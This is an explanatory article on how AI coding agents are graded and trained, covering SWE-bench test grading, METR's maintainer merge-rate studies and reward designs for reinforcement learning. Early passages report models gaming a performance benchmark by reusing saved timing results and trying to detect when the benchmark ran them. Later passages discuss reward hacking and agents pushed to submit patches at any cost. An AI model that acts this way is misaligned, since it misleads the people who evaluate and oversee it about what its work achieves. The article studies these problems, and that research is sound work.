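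Other cases are harder to classify. Hugging Face's Datasets library can fetch rows much faster if the row numbers are consecutive. The human patch checks every number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checks only the first, middle and last. In the list [0, 1, 2, 7, 4], those three are in the right positions, so the code treats the whole list as consecutive and returns row 3 instead of row 7. Claude's patch is wrong, but the error could be an ordinary mistake.

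GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a table of answers for all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. Shetty and Jain call this a hack. But a table that covers every input gives correct answers, and programmers have long used tables for speed. The stronger objection is that GPT-5 replaced a built-in function with an ordinary Python one that lacks some of its features. Shetty and Jain concede that the definition of reward hacking can be ambiguous. Their detector is also given the expert's patch, so it might be too quick to flag good solutions that look nothing like that patch. They checked hundreds of its verdicts by hand but give no error rate.

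Models also gamed SWE-fficiency. Some patches saved results from one timing run for use in the next, and others tried to detect when the benchmark was running them. The researchers changed the grading program to reject both. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a smaller benchmark of twelve tasks, concludes that raw speed-up is an unreliable measure because large gains may come from timing errors, shortcuts or overfitting to visible tests.

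### What speed leaves out

A faster patch can be a worse contribution even if nobody cheated. Maintainers may prefer slower code because it uses less memory, works with older programs or is easier to understand. Shetty and colleagues list memory use, maintainability and conventional style among the qualities their benchmark does not measure.

In a SWE-fficiency task from pandas, a data-analysis library, the expert made a conversion function 1.38 times faster by changing how it steps through the data. GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times faster, which is 1.43 times the expert's speedup. But Ma and colleagues use the pair to show how model patches can be harder to maintain. They found that experts usually made small changes that fitted the existing code, while models often stored results for reuse, added special cases for particular inputs, or replaced functions that the whole program uses. The researchers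 judged the patches themselves, without a blind comparison, and newer models may write better code.

The TIFF patch may also have broken support for BigTIFF, a variant for very large files. The code that Shetty and colleagues published assumes the classic layout, with 12-byte entries and 4-byte addresses, so it would misread BigTIFF's 20-byte entries and 8-byte addresses. If that version of Pillow could open BigTIFF files before the patch, the benchmark's tests did not detect the regression.

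None of this makes the human patch the best available. A constraint such as compatibility can justify a slower patch, but only with evidence that the constraint existed and that the faster patch violates it. Without that evidence, any weakness in the human's code could be excused as a sensible compromise.

Judging whether a solution is better than the reference therefore requires a separate standard, which the human patch must also meet. Some of the checks can be automated. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific and other performance-critical code, times each submission on fresh inputs drawn from secret seeds, so a model can't prepare for them. It flagged only 54 of 10,633 submissions as suspicious. A script could also set a memory limit or run old programs against the new code. Readability is harder to check automatically, and the people who would maintain the code are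 the best judges of it.

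## Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

A maintainer who merges a patch takes responsibility for it. Someone will have to read the code, debug it and build on it, perhaps years after the contributor has lost interest. Maintainers therefore often ask for changes to a patch that already works.

### What reviewers look at

Maintainers weigh a pull request's quality, its fit with the project's style and architecture, and its test coverage, according to earlier research summarised in *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025). SWE-bench scores reflect very little of this. A model can duplicate an existing function, give its variables confusing names and add no tests, and still receive full credit.

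Reviewers also prefer small, focused changes, partly because large ones take longer to check. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how well the tests in SWE-bench Verified detect unnecessary changes. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. In the human reference patches, 33% of the blocks could be individually removed without making a test fail. When the researchers tried extra inputs, only 3% of the blocks still looked unnecessary. The benchmark's tests therefore can't distinguish unnecessary code from useful code that they don't test.

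Some rejections have little to do with the code. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined 5,000 rejected pull requests from forks, which are separate copies of a project, and found technical concerns in only 17.3%. Nearly a quarter were duplicates or had been superseded by other work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's earlier contact with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than the presence of tests did. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers who close pull requests as "AI slop" sometimes cite the project's AI policy.

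A study of benchmark patches avoids most of these complications. The project wanted each change, since it merged a version of it, and reviewers can judge a patch without knowing who wrote it.

### METR's first comparison

METR's first comparison was small and relied on its own staff. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

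The agent passed the human contributors' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test. In all four, the agent had not written adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read. One of the four did not properly implement the core function.

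In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji, some of which are stored as several characters. Its code passed the thorough human-written tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily and did not use an existing function that counts visible characters. The agent's tests and documentation were also inadequate. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

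For the four passing patches, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. So the agent may have done much of the work even when a maintainer wouldn't accept the result. These estimates are rough, though, and four patches is a tiny sample. The reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and they compared each patch with the human one knowing which was which. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines.

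### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that fixed several of these problems. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 model patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Apparently 265 of the 296 patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 were part of the separate check on unfair tests. The main analysis covers patches that had passed and assumes maintainers would reject those that failed.

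The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the right point in their history. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, but not which ones came from models. It asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions, both of which helped the models: they were to overlook missing tests, and METR had already removed stray debugging files from the patches. Because different models had attempted the same issues, each maintainer saw some issues several times, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient.

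The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches, mixed in with the model patches. The projects had once merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR took this as a measure of how inconsistent reviewers are. If maintainers turn down 32% of patches that were good enough to merge, they will presumably turn down a similar share of equally good patches from models. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches on 34%. The adjusted merge rate is 34/0.68 = 50%, so the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 26 points to 10.

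Across the five models, the gap between the test score and the merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. One can work out the average merge rate $m$ from the difference between those two gaps:

$$\frac{m}{0.68}-m=34.9-24.2=10.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx 23$$

The average test score must then be about 58%. So maintainers would have merged about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, which is between the unadjusted rejection rate of about 61% and the adjusted rate of about 42%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejection rate at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures.

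### How solid is the 68%?

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the lower end and 29 at the upper end, so maintainers were stricter than the tests in either case.

Inconsistent reviewing may not be the only reason maintainers rejected some of the human patches. Some patches may have been mediocre when the project merged them, or the project's standards may have risen since. Dividing by 0.68 would then overstate the models' performance. On the other hand, some maintainers may have recognised the human patches as code already in their project, which would make 68% too high.

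A human reference patch is also usually the final version, with any changes reviewers asked for, while a model's patch is a first draft. The fairest comparison would be with human first drafts, but METR didn't collect any. It warns against treating the study as a comparison of people and AI on equal terms.

The 68% is in itself awkward for a benchmark that uses merged patches as its standard. Maintainers of the same projects, reviewing the same code some years later, would have declined to merge almost a third of it.

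### Why did they reject working patches?

Many of the patches didn't work. METR asked for the main reason for each rejection and sorted the answers by severity. From mildest to most severe, the categories were poor code quality, including bad style and departures from the project's conventions; breaking other code; and failures of core functionality, where a patch had bugs or didn't resolve the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

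These are false acceptances, the same kind of error that SWE-ABS and PatchDiff detect by running more tests. Those studies suggest that between 10% and 20% of passing patches are wrong. If so, wrong behaviour would account for a quarter to a half of the 42% that maintainers would reject after the adjustment. Most of the other rejections are presumably about quality. The estimate is crude because the studies used different agents and tasks, but it means better tests could close part of the gap.

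Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the recent Claude models'.

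Simon Ritter, deputy CTO at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. He noted that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code, and suggested that the functional rejections point to insufficient tests. He is right that style is partly a matter of taste, and the 68% baseline supports him. But the maintainers' more detailed ratings suggest that taste explains only part of the difference between the human and model patches.

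### How close were the rejected patches?

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to one they would merge, from 0% to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. So about one human patch in six was nearly ready but still not accepted.

METR recalculated the models' results with a score of 80% as the pass mark. The unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. If every accepted patch scored at least 80%, METR's averages imply roughly this split:

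| Maintainers' view | Model patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40% | 68% |
| Rejected, but at least 80% of the way there | 20% | 17% |
| Less than 80% of the way there | 40% | 15% |

Near misses (the middle row) were about equally common in both groups. The extra rejections of model patches are mostly in the bottom row, among patches that needed substantial work. Fussiness about details would mostly have produced more near misses instead. A yes/no verdict puts a patch with a badly named variable in the same category as one that needs rewriting.

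### Is the gap growing?

The models in the study came out between mid-2024 and late 2025. Over that period, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. This could mean that models improved more at passing tests than at writing code that maintainers would accept.

The evidence that test scores are rising faster than merge rates is weak. The standard error of the difference is 5.5 points, so it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference also depends on which of the five models are included. Without GPT-5, which wasn't state of the art on this benchmark when it came out, it falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varies by project. Test scores rose faster than merge rates by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest, but merge rates rose faster on scikit-learn.

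METR also converted the results into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fitted a curve to the success rate at each task length $t$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\log t)}} \qquad T_{50}=e^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the model's overall success and $\beta$ how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. The difference looks so large partly because Verified tasks don't vary much in length, which makes $\beta$ hard to estimate. If $\beta$ is small, a moderate drop in success changes $T_{50}$ a lot. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but it found the estimates far too noisy to compare growth rates.

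The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that merge rates hadn't risen since early 2025. The author used three rules to predict each model's merge rate from the other four, then compared the squared errors. The error was 0.0129 for a rising line, 0.0117 for a single step upwards, and 0.0100 for a constant. Since the constant predicted best, the author concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

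Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a simple rule often predicts best even when there is a real trend, because omitting any one point can tilt the fitted line. The constant that predicted best also implies that nothing changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large increase. Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that METR's sequence mixes Sonnet models with the larger Opus, and that it stops before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear improvement. Patches can also improve without the merge rate rising. According to METR, Opus 4's patches were better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many still weren't good enough for a maintainer to merge.

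The post acknowledges that newer models may have improved, and its narrower claim, that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully, was fair at the time. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research, though this is not a measure of how often maintainers would merge a patch.

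### Would newer models do better?

METR doesn't claim that its five models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. They all used the same agent program, and each got one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The reviewing conditions were also artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers had to spot bugs and style violations by eye, without automated checks.

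The study's biggest limit now is its age, since the newest model it tested is Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast. At that rate, going from 8 minutes to 50 by the maintainers' standard would take 8 to 16 months. METR's *Notes* list no repeat of the study through November 2026, so Becker's expectation remains untested on these tasks. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades patches by whether a maintainer would merge them.

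Goel and colleagues examined 6,728 passing patches on Verified from 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human did. Outside test files, the models changed only 1.09 times as many. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) and documentation (13%), which METR's reviewers had found lacking in 2025, so the extra length is weak evidence that maintainers would reject the patches.

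The models' patches also contained about as little unnecessary code as the humans'. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in a model's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a human's. When the researchers added their extra inputs, the models' share was 4.5 points lower than the humans'. But this stricter check favours the humans, because it counts a block as necessary if it changes behaviour in the same way as the human patch. A short patch can also be hard to review, and *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) notes that a longer, explicit solution may be easier to understand than a short, complicated one.

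Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that within about a year, AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right. He is only one maintainer, but his experience suggests that METR's figures are out of date.

Merge rates on GitHub are much higher than METR's. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of agents' pull requests that reorganised existing code, though many of the merged ones introduced new style warnings. These figures are hard to compare with a blind review, because people choose which patches to submit and may have corrected the agent's work first. Some projects also seem to review agents' work only briefly. *How Do Agents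 Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests for faster code and 65% of humans'. The median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' patches and more than two and a half hours for humans'.

What happens after the merge may be more informative. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from coding agents and 5,044 from humans in the same popular projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. However, 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent, so the extra work for human programmers may be smaller than the ratio suggests.

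Reviewing patches also takes time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies as they adopted AI tools. After companies introduced coding agents, programmers became more productive, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so not all of the extra productivity turned into finished software.

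## What does an all-or-nothing reward leave out in training?

A model in training usually gets only a reward of 1 if its patch passes every required test or 0 if it doesn't, whereas a maintainer who rejects a patch can explain what is wrong with it. Even if the tests classify every patch correctly, the reward doesn't show how close a failed patch came or how good a successful one is.

### From test results to a training signal

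In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding model typically makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, each in its own copy of the repository. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the issue to submitting a patch. As in SWE-RL, the optimiser makes rollouts that scored above the average for that set of attempts more likely and the others less likely.

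The standard method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to a paper called DeepSeekMath. If $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the rollout's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. A common variant, leave-one-out, compares each reward with the average of the other seven and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It gives 0.86 for a pass and −0.29 for a failure.

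Every step in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent finds the right file and diagnoses the bug correctly but then makes a careless edit, training discourages the search and the diagnosis along with the edit. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that applying one advantage to thousands of tokens makes learning noisy and inefficient. It also notes that a binary reward encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", since a wrong patch scores no worse than admitting failure.

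### Groups that carry no signal

If all eight rollouts get the same reward, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group. When each rollout passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

One could keep sampling until the group contains both a pass and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that this takes $1/(p(1-p))-1$ rollouts on average, where $p$ is the probability that a rollout passes.

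| Chance that a rollout passes | Chance that eight rollouts carry no signal | Average rollouts needed for a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 50 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 20 |

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models at Baidu on batches of 64 software tasks, with eight rollouts per task. On average, only 25.9 tasks per batch had both passing and failing rollouts for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 30.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The rollouts for the other tasks, more than half of the total, contributed nothing, even though each training step took 27 to 39 minutes.

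A popular remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard the uniform groups and sample more tasks until the batch is full. This gives every update a full set of useful comparisons, but it removes most of the hard tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training towards tasks of middling difficulty. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no sampling method can help if the model has no chance of solving a task. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes a coding agent trained only by reinforcement learning, reports limited progress on two alternative sets of training tasks, where the model often failed all of its attempts at a task.

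Zhu and colleagues instead changed where the rollouts start. If only one or two of the eight pass, their method replays the opening steps of a successful rollout and has the model continue from there. If six or seven pass, it replays the opening steps of a failed one. The aim is a pass rate near 50%, which gives the most pairs of a passing and a failing rollout to compare. A group of eight has 16 such pairs when four rollouts pass and 7 when only one does. For the smaller model, the number of useful groups rose from 25.9 to 36.7, and the model reached the original method's best score in half the time. The method can't help when every rollout in a group fails, because it needs a successful one to replay.

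### Why the share of tests passed is a poor substitute

Failed rollouts often contain useful work. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, studied the failures of the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. The median failed rollout still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. An obvious way to use this information is to set the reward to the share of tests passed.

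If a task has 3 fail-to-pass tests and 97 pass-to-pass tests, and the reward is the fraction of tests that pass, a patch that changes nothing scores 0.97. A patch that fixes two of the three failing tests but breaks five others scores 0.94. A maintainer might also prefer no change to the second patch, so this ranking is defensible. But a complete repair gains only 0.03 over doing nothing, while a bad edit can lose far more.

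Suppose six of eight rollouts change nothing, one repairs everything, and one introduces a syntax error that makes every test fail. The average score is 0.8525. The complete repair scores 0.1475 above average, and each do-nothing rollout scores 0.1175 above. Each do-nothing rollout is therefore reinforced about 80% as strongly as the complete repair, and there are six of them. With a binary reward, all six would score below average.

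Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw something like this in *CodeLift* when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on R2E-Gym tasks, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified collapsed, and they stopped the run after 50 steps under a preset rule. By then, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. When they scored a common set of patches with this reward, the average penalty for losing functionality was 3.71 times the average reward for gaining some.

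Xu and colleagues blame three imbalances in the tests. One, shown in the example above, is that tests of existing behaviour greatly outnumber tests of the requested change. Another is that easy tests outnumber hard ones. Most tests in their training set pass on nearly every patch the model writes, so a patch can score well while failing every hard test.

The remaining imbalance comes from repeated tests, as in a task from pandas. The issue had three requirements: warn whenever someone used any of three internal classes, remove those classes from the module's visible names, and keep an existing function usable. The warning had three tests, one for each class, while the other requirements had one test each. Four further tests passed on every patch. One patch added the warnings but left the names wrong and broke the function, and it passed seven of the nine tests. Another omitted the warnings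 but met the other two requirements, and it passed six. Scoring by the share of tests passed therefore ranks the first patch higher, even though it met fewer requirements.

Balancing old and new behaviour is fairly easy. Xu and colleagues tried the harmonic mean of the pass rates on tests of each, which gives zero to a patch that fixes nothing. This prevented the collapse, but the trained model solved 34.45% of Verified, about the same as with a binary reward (34.63%).

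### Partial credit with a penalty for breaking things

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI gave partial credit only for new behaviour. Their reward is the share of fail-to-pass tests that a patch passes, but it drops to zero if the patch breaks any pass-to-pass test. A patch that passes 3 of 12 fail-to-pass tests scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 pass-to-pass tests scores 0.

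After training on 1,700 expert-written tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code improved from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. The researchers did only one training run, with no binary-reward run for comparison, so the gains could come mostly from the tasks rather than the reward.

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the binary reward for the final patch and added small rewards for individual steps. Whenever the agent changes the code, the system applies the same change to a second copy of the repository and runs the tests there in the background. A step earns credit if it repairs a failing test and loses credit if it breaks a working one. Any breakage carries a minimum penalty, so a single broken test still matters among hundreds. Breaking a test and then repairing it earns nothing overall.

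SWE-MILE also rewards an agent for opening relevant files, which may mean the files that the human patch changed. This should help a model that has trouble finding the right code in a large codebase. But it also makes the reward depend partly on the human solution again, because a model that fixes the bug in a different file earns less for this step. The harm is limited because the reward for opening files is small compared with the one for passing all the tests.

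### How CodeLift weights the tests

CodeLift tries to correct all three imbalances without anyone having to label the tests. It works from the results of the model's own rollouts.

For each task, it builds a table with a row for every final patch and a column for every test. Tests that pass on exactly the same patches go into one test group, since they probably check the same thing. Patches that pass exactly the same tests go into one patch group. If $d_g$ is the share of patch groups that fail test group $g$, the weight of that test group is

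$$w_g=\frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

A patch's score is the total weight of the test groups it passes. Hard tests count for more, and tests that always pass or fail together count as one group.

The earlier example shows how this works, with three patches instead of eight to keep the arithmetic short. The first patch changes nothing, the second fixes two of the three failing tests but breaks five others, and the third fixes the same two and breaks nothing. Only the first patch fails the two repaired tests, so that group has $d=1/3$. All three patches fail the remaining test, so it has $d=1$. Only the second patch fails the group of five broken tests, which also has $d=1/3$. The other 92 tests always pass, so they have $d=0$. Dividing each group's $d$ by the sum of all four gives weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

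| Patch | Binary reward | Share of tests passed | Surge AI's reward | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fixes two, breaks five | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fixes two, breaks nothing | 0 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from these patches, while CodeLift gives the last one a clearly higher score than the rest. But CodeLift's scores depend on which patches are in the group. The patch that changes nothing gets 0.2 only because another patch broke five tests, and without that patch in the group it would get 0.

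The weights also change as the model improves. Once every patch passes a test, that test's weight falls to zero and is shared among the harder tests. Xu and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that needs no extra rollouts. But the largest weight goes to tests that every patch fails, and some of those may be unfair. Such a test doesn't separate the final patches until one happens to pass it, and that patch then gets a large reward.

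### Scoring the work in progress

CodeLift also uses its weights to assign credit to each part of a rollout separately. Agents usually run tests of their own after an edit. CodeLift saves the code each time they do, later runs the hidden tests on each saved version, and divides the rollout wherever the results changed. Each part gets an advantage equal to the code's score at the end of that part minus the average final score of the other rollouts.

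In one NumPy task, the agent had to make the library read version numbers like 10.0.1. Its first edit was correct and passed all eight tests, but it then rewrote the whole pattern, and five of the tests failed. If the reward depends only on the final patch, both parts of the rollout get an advantage of −0.52. CodeLift gives the part with the correct edit +0.14 and keeps −0.52 for the rewrite.

CodeLift can also penalize useful work. In a task from aiohttp, a Python web library, an agent added a necessary version check without importing a name that the check used, which broke two more tests. It then added the import, and all 66 tests passed. CodeLift scores the step that added the check at −0.86, although the check was correct and stayed in the final patch. Scoring parts of a rollout is therefore still fairly crude, though less so than giving the whole rollout a single score.

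### Did CodeLift help?

Xu and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards and tested it on all of Verified and on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt.

| Training reward | Verified | Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| Binary | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Share of tests passed | Stopped at step 50 | Stopped at step 50 |
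| Harmonic mean of old and new | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| CodeLift, final patches only | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| CodeLift | 38.30% | 20.16% |

CodeLift beat the binary reward by 3.67 points on Verified and 3.62 on Pro. On average, 75.1% of its groups carried a signal, compared with 47.9% for the binary reward. It needed no extra rollouts, but it tested an average of 2.35 additional versions of the code per rollout.

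The 95% interval for the gain on Verified runs from 2.1 to 5.3 points. That interval covers variation between tasks but not between training runs, and the researchers trained each version of this model only once. Reinforcement learning runs can vary a good deal, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The weights added 1.20 points on Verified and 3.34 on Pro, while scoring work in progress added 2.47 on Verified and 0.28 on Pro. It isn't obvious why each part helped more on a different benchmark.

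A second experiment used Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, and training tasks from SWE-rebench. CodeLift again did better than the binary reward, but its advantage on Pro was only 1.0 to 1.7 points. Training with the binary reward barely changed the model's score on that benchmark.

### Letting the model rank its own attempts

Tests can't distinguish between two patches that fail in exactly the same way, even if one agent found the cause of the bug and the other never opened the right file. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model being trained compare such attempts itself, a method they call Behavioral Self-Rewarding.

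After the tests run, the method separates the passing rollouts from the failing ones and compares rollouts only within each set. For each pair, the model reads a summary of the two agents' actions and the output they saw, without their private reasoning. It chooses the better rollout and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. For failures, the criteria include whether the agent searched the right part of the code, gathered useful evidence and made a plausible edit. A group of eight failures requires 20 comparisons.

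A statistical model turns the preferences into a score $q_i$ between −1 and 1 for each rollout, with close calls set to zero. The reward is then

$$R_i=\begin{cases}1+a_1q_i & \text{if the patch passes}\\ a_0q_i & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

The constants $a_0$ and $a_1$ control how much the rankings matter. A pass earns at least $1-a_1$ and a failure earns at most $a_0$, so as long as $a_0+a_1<1$, every pass scores higher than every failure, however inaccurate the model's rankings are. In the main experiments, $a_0$ was 0.15 and $a_1$ was 0, so failures scored between −0.15 and 0.15 and every pass scored 1.

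A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for 400 steps solved 34.7% of Verified with this reward, compared with 32.1% with the binary reward alone. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 35.5%, compared with 34.4%, a difference within the variation between repeated evaluations. To test whether the rankings mattered, the researchers gave the smaller model random bonuses of the same size in a shorter run. It scored 30.9% with random bonuses, 31.0% with the binary reward alone, and 33.2% with the real rankings.

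The name "self-rewarding" slightly overstates the model's independence, because the judge is given the human reference patch and the agent is not. Wu and colleagues supply the patch so the judge can identify which actions were relevant, and the reward doesn't directly measure similarity to it. But because the patch shows where the human made the fix, the judge will probably give a failed attempt a higher score if it was heading the same way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the human solution rather than the model's own judgement.

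Ranking the successful rollouts as well as the failures didn't help. The smaller model scored 33.1%, about the same as with rankings for failures alone. But the successes were ranked on whether the agent was efficient, made a targeted fix and avoided brittle changes, and Wu and colleagues evaluated the model with pass/fail tests, which can't detect most of these qualities. The model might have learned to write patches that maintainers like better without any change in its score.

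### The case for the binary reward

Together AI chose a binary reward for DeepSWE because it is simple, and in 200 training steps the agent's score on Verified rose from 23% to 42%. The agent also began to think of unusual inputs and to run the project's existing tests before submitting, although neither habit was explicitly part of the reward. The developers give only a few examples of this, but it makes sense that rewarding an agent for passing all the tests would encourage these habits, since it needs them to pass reliably.

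In practice, even this reward needs adjustment. Together AI excluded rollouts that ran out of time or steps, because an agent might fix the bug by accident, carry on editing random files, and still get full credit. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes forcing a submission and adjusting the reward because agents kept writing and rewriting tests without ever submitting a patch.

A stronger argument for the binary reward is that a model can't earn it with half a solution. The developers of DeepCoder, a model for programming problems, rewarded a program only if it passed all of the problem's 15 most challenging tests. *Open, Compact Code Generator* explains that they wanted to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that rewards for individual steps can lead to reward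 hacking when they don't match the final goal.

The best direct evidence comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three small models on contest-style programming problems, using either the binary reward or the share of tests passed, and kept everything else the same. In their main experiment, rewarding the share of tests passed gave faster progress at first, but the final scores were nearly equal, at 40.9% and 40.6%. For 97% of the training problems, either both versions of the model could solve the problem or neither could. With 16 attempts per problem, the version trained on the binary reward scored 2 points higher. Giving hard tests more weight didn't help, nor did starting with partial credit and switching to the binary reward later.

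Li and colleagues found that a program that passes more tests isn't necessarily closer to correct. One problem gives a grid of numbers and requires, for each number, the product of all the others, reduced modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything together and divided by each number in turn. The product became enormous, and no small edit could have fixed the program, but it still passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to a correct method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on the share of tests passed pushed the model towards the first program.

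The researchers measured how common this is on 392 problems where every rollout had failed. In 57.4% of them, at least one rollout with an unpromising approach had a positive advantage while one with a nearly correct approach had a negative advantage. That figure may be too high, because a language model judged which approaches were promising, and it counted an approach as unpromising if its basic algorithm differed from the reference solution's. The researchers also tried a single training step on each group and checked whether a known correct solution became more likely. Its likelihood hardly changed, apparently because updates in different directions cancelled out.

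Contest problems, unlike pull requests, have no existing program to break. Xu and colleagues' results still support Li and colleagues' main conclusion, because the plain share of tests passed did even worse as a reward on repositories, where it collapsed. But CodeLift and Behavioral Self-Rewarding both beat the binary reward, by roughly 1 to 4 points. Partial credit seems to help when it separates useful progress from tests that happen to pass, and when failed solutions can't score higher than successful ones. CodeLift also guarantees the second condition, because a patch scores 1 if it passes every test and less if it fails any.

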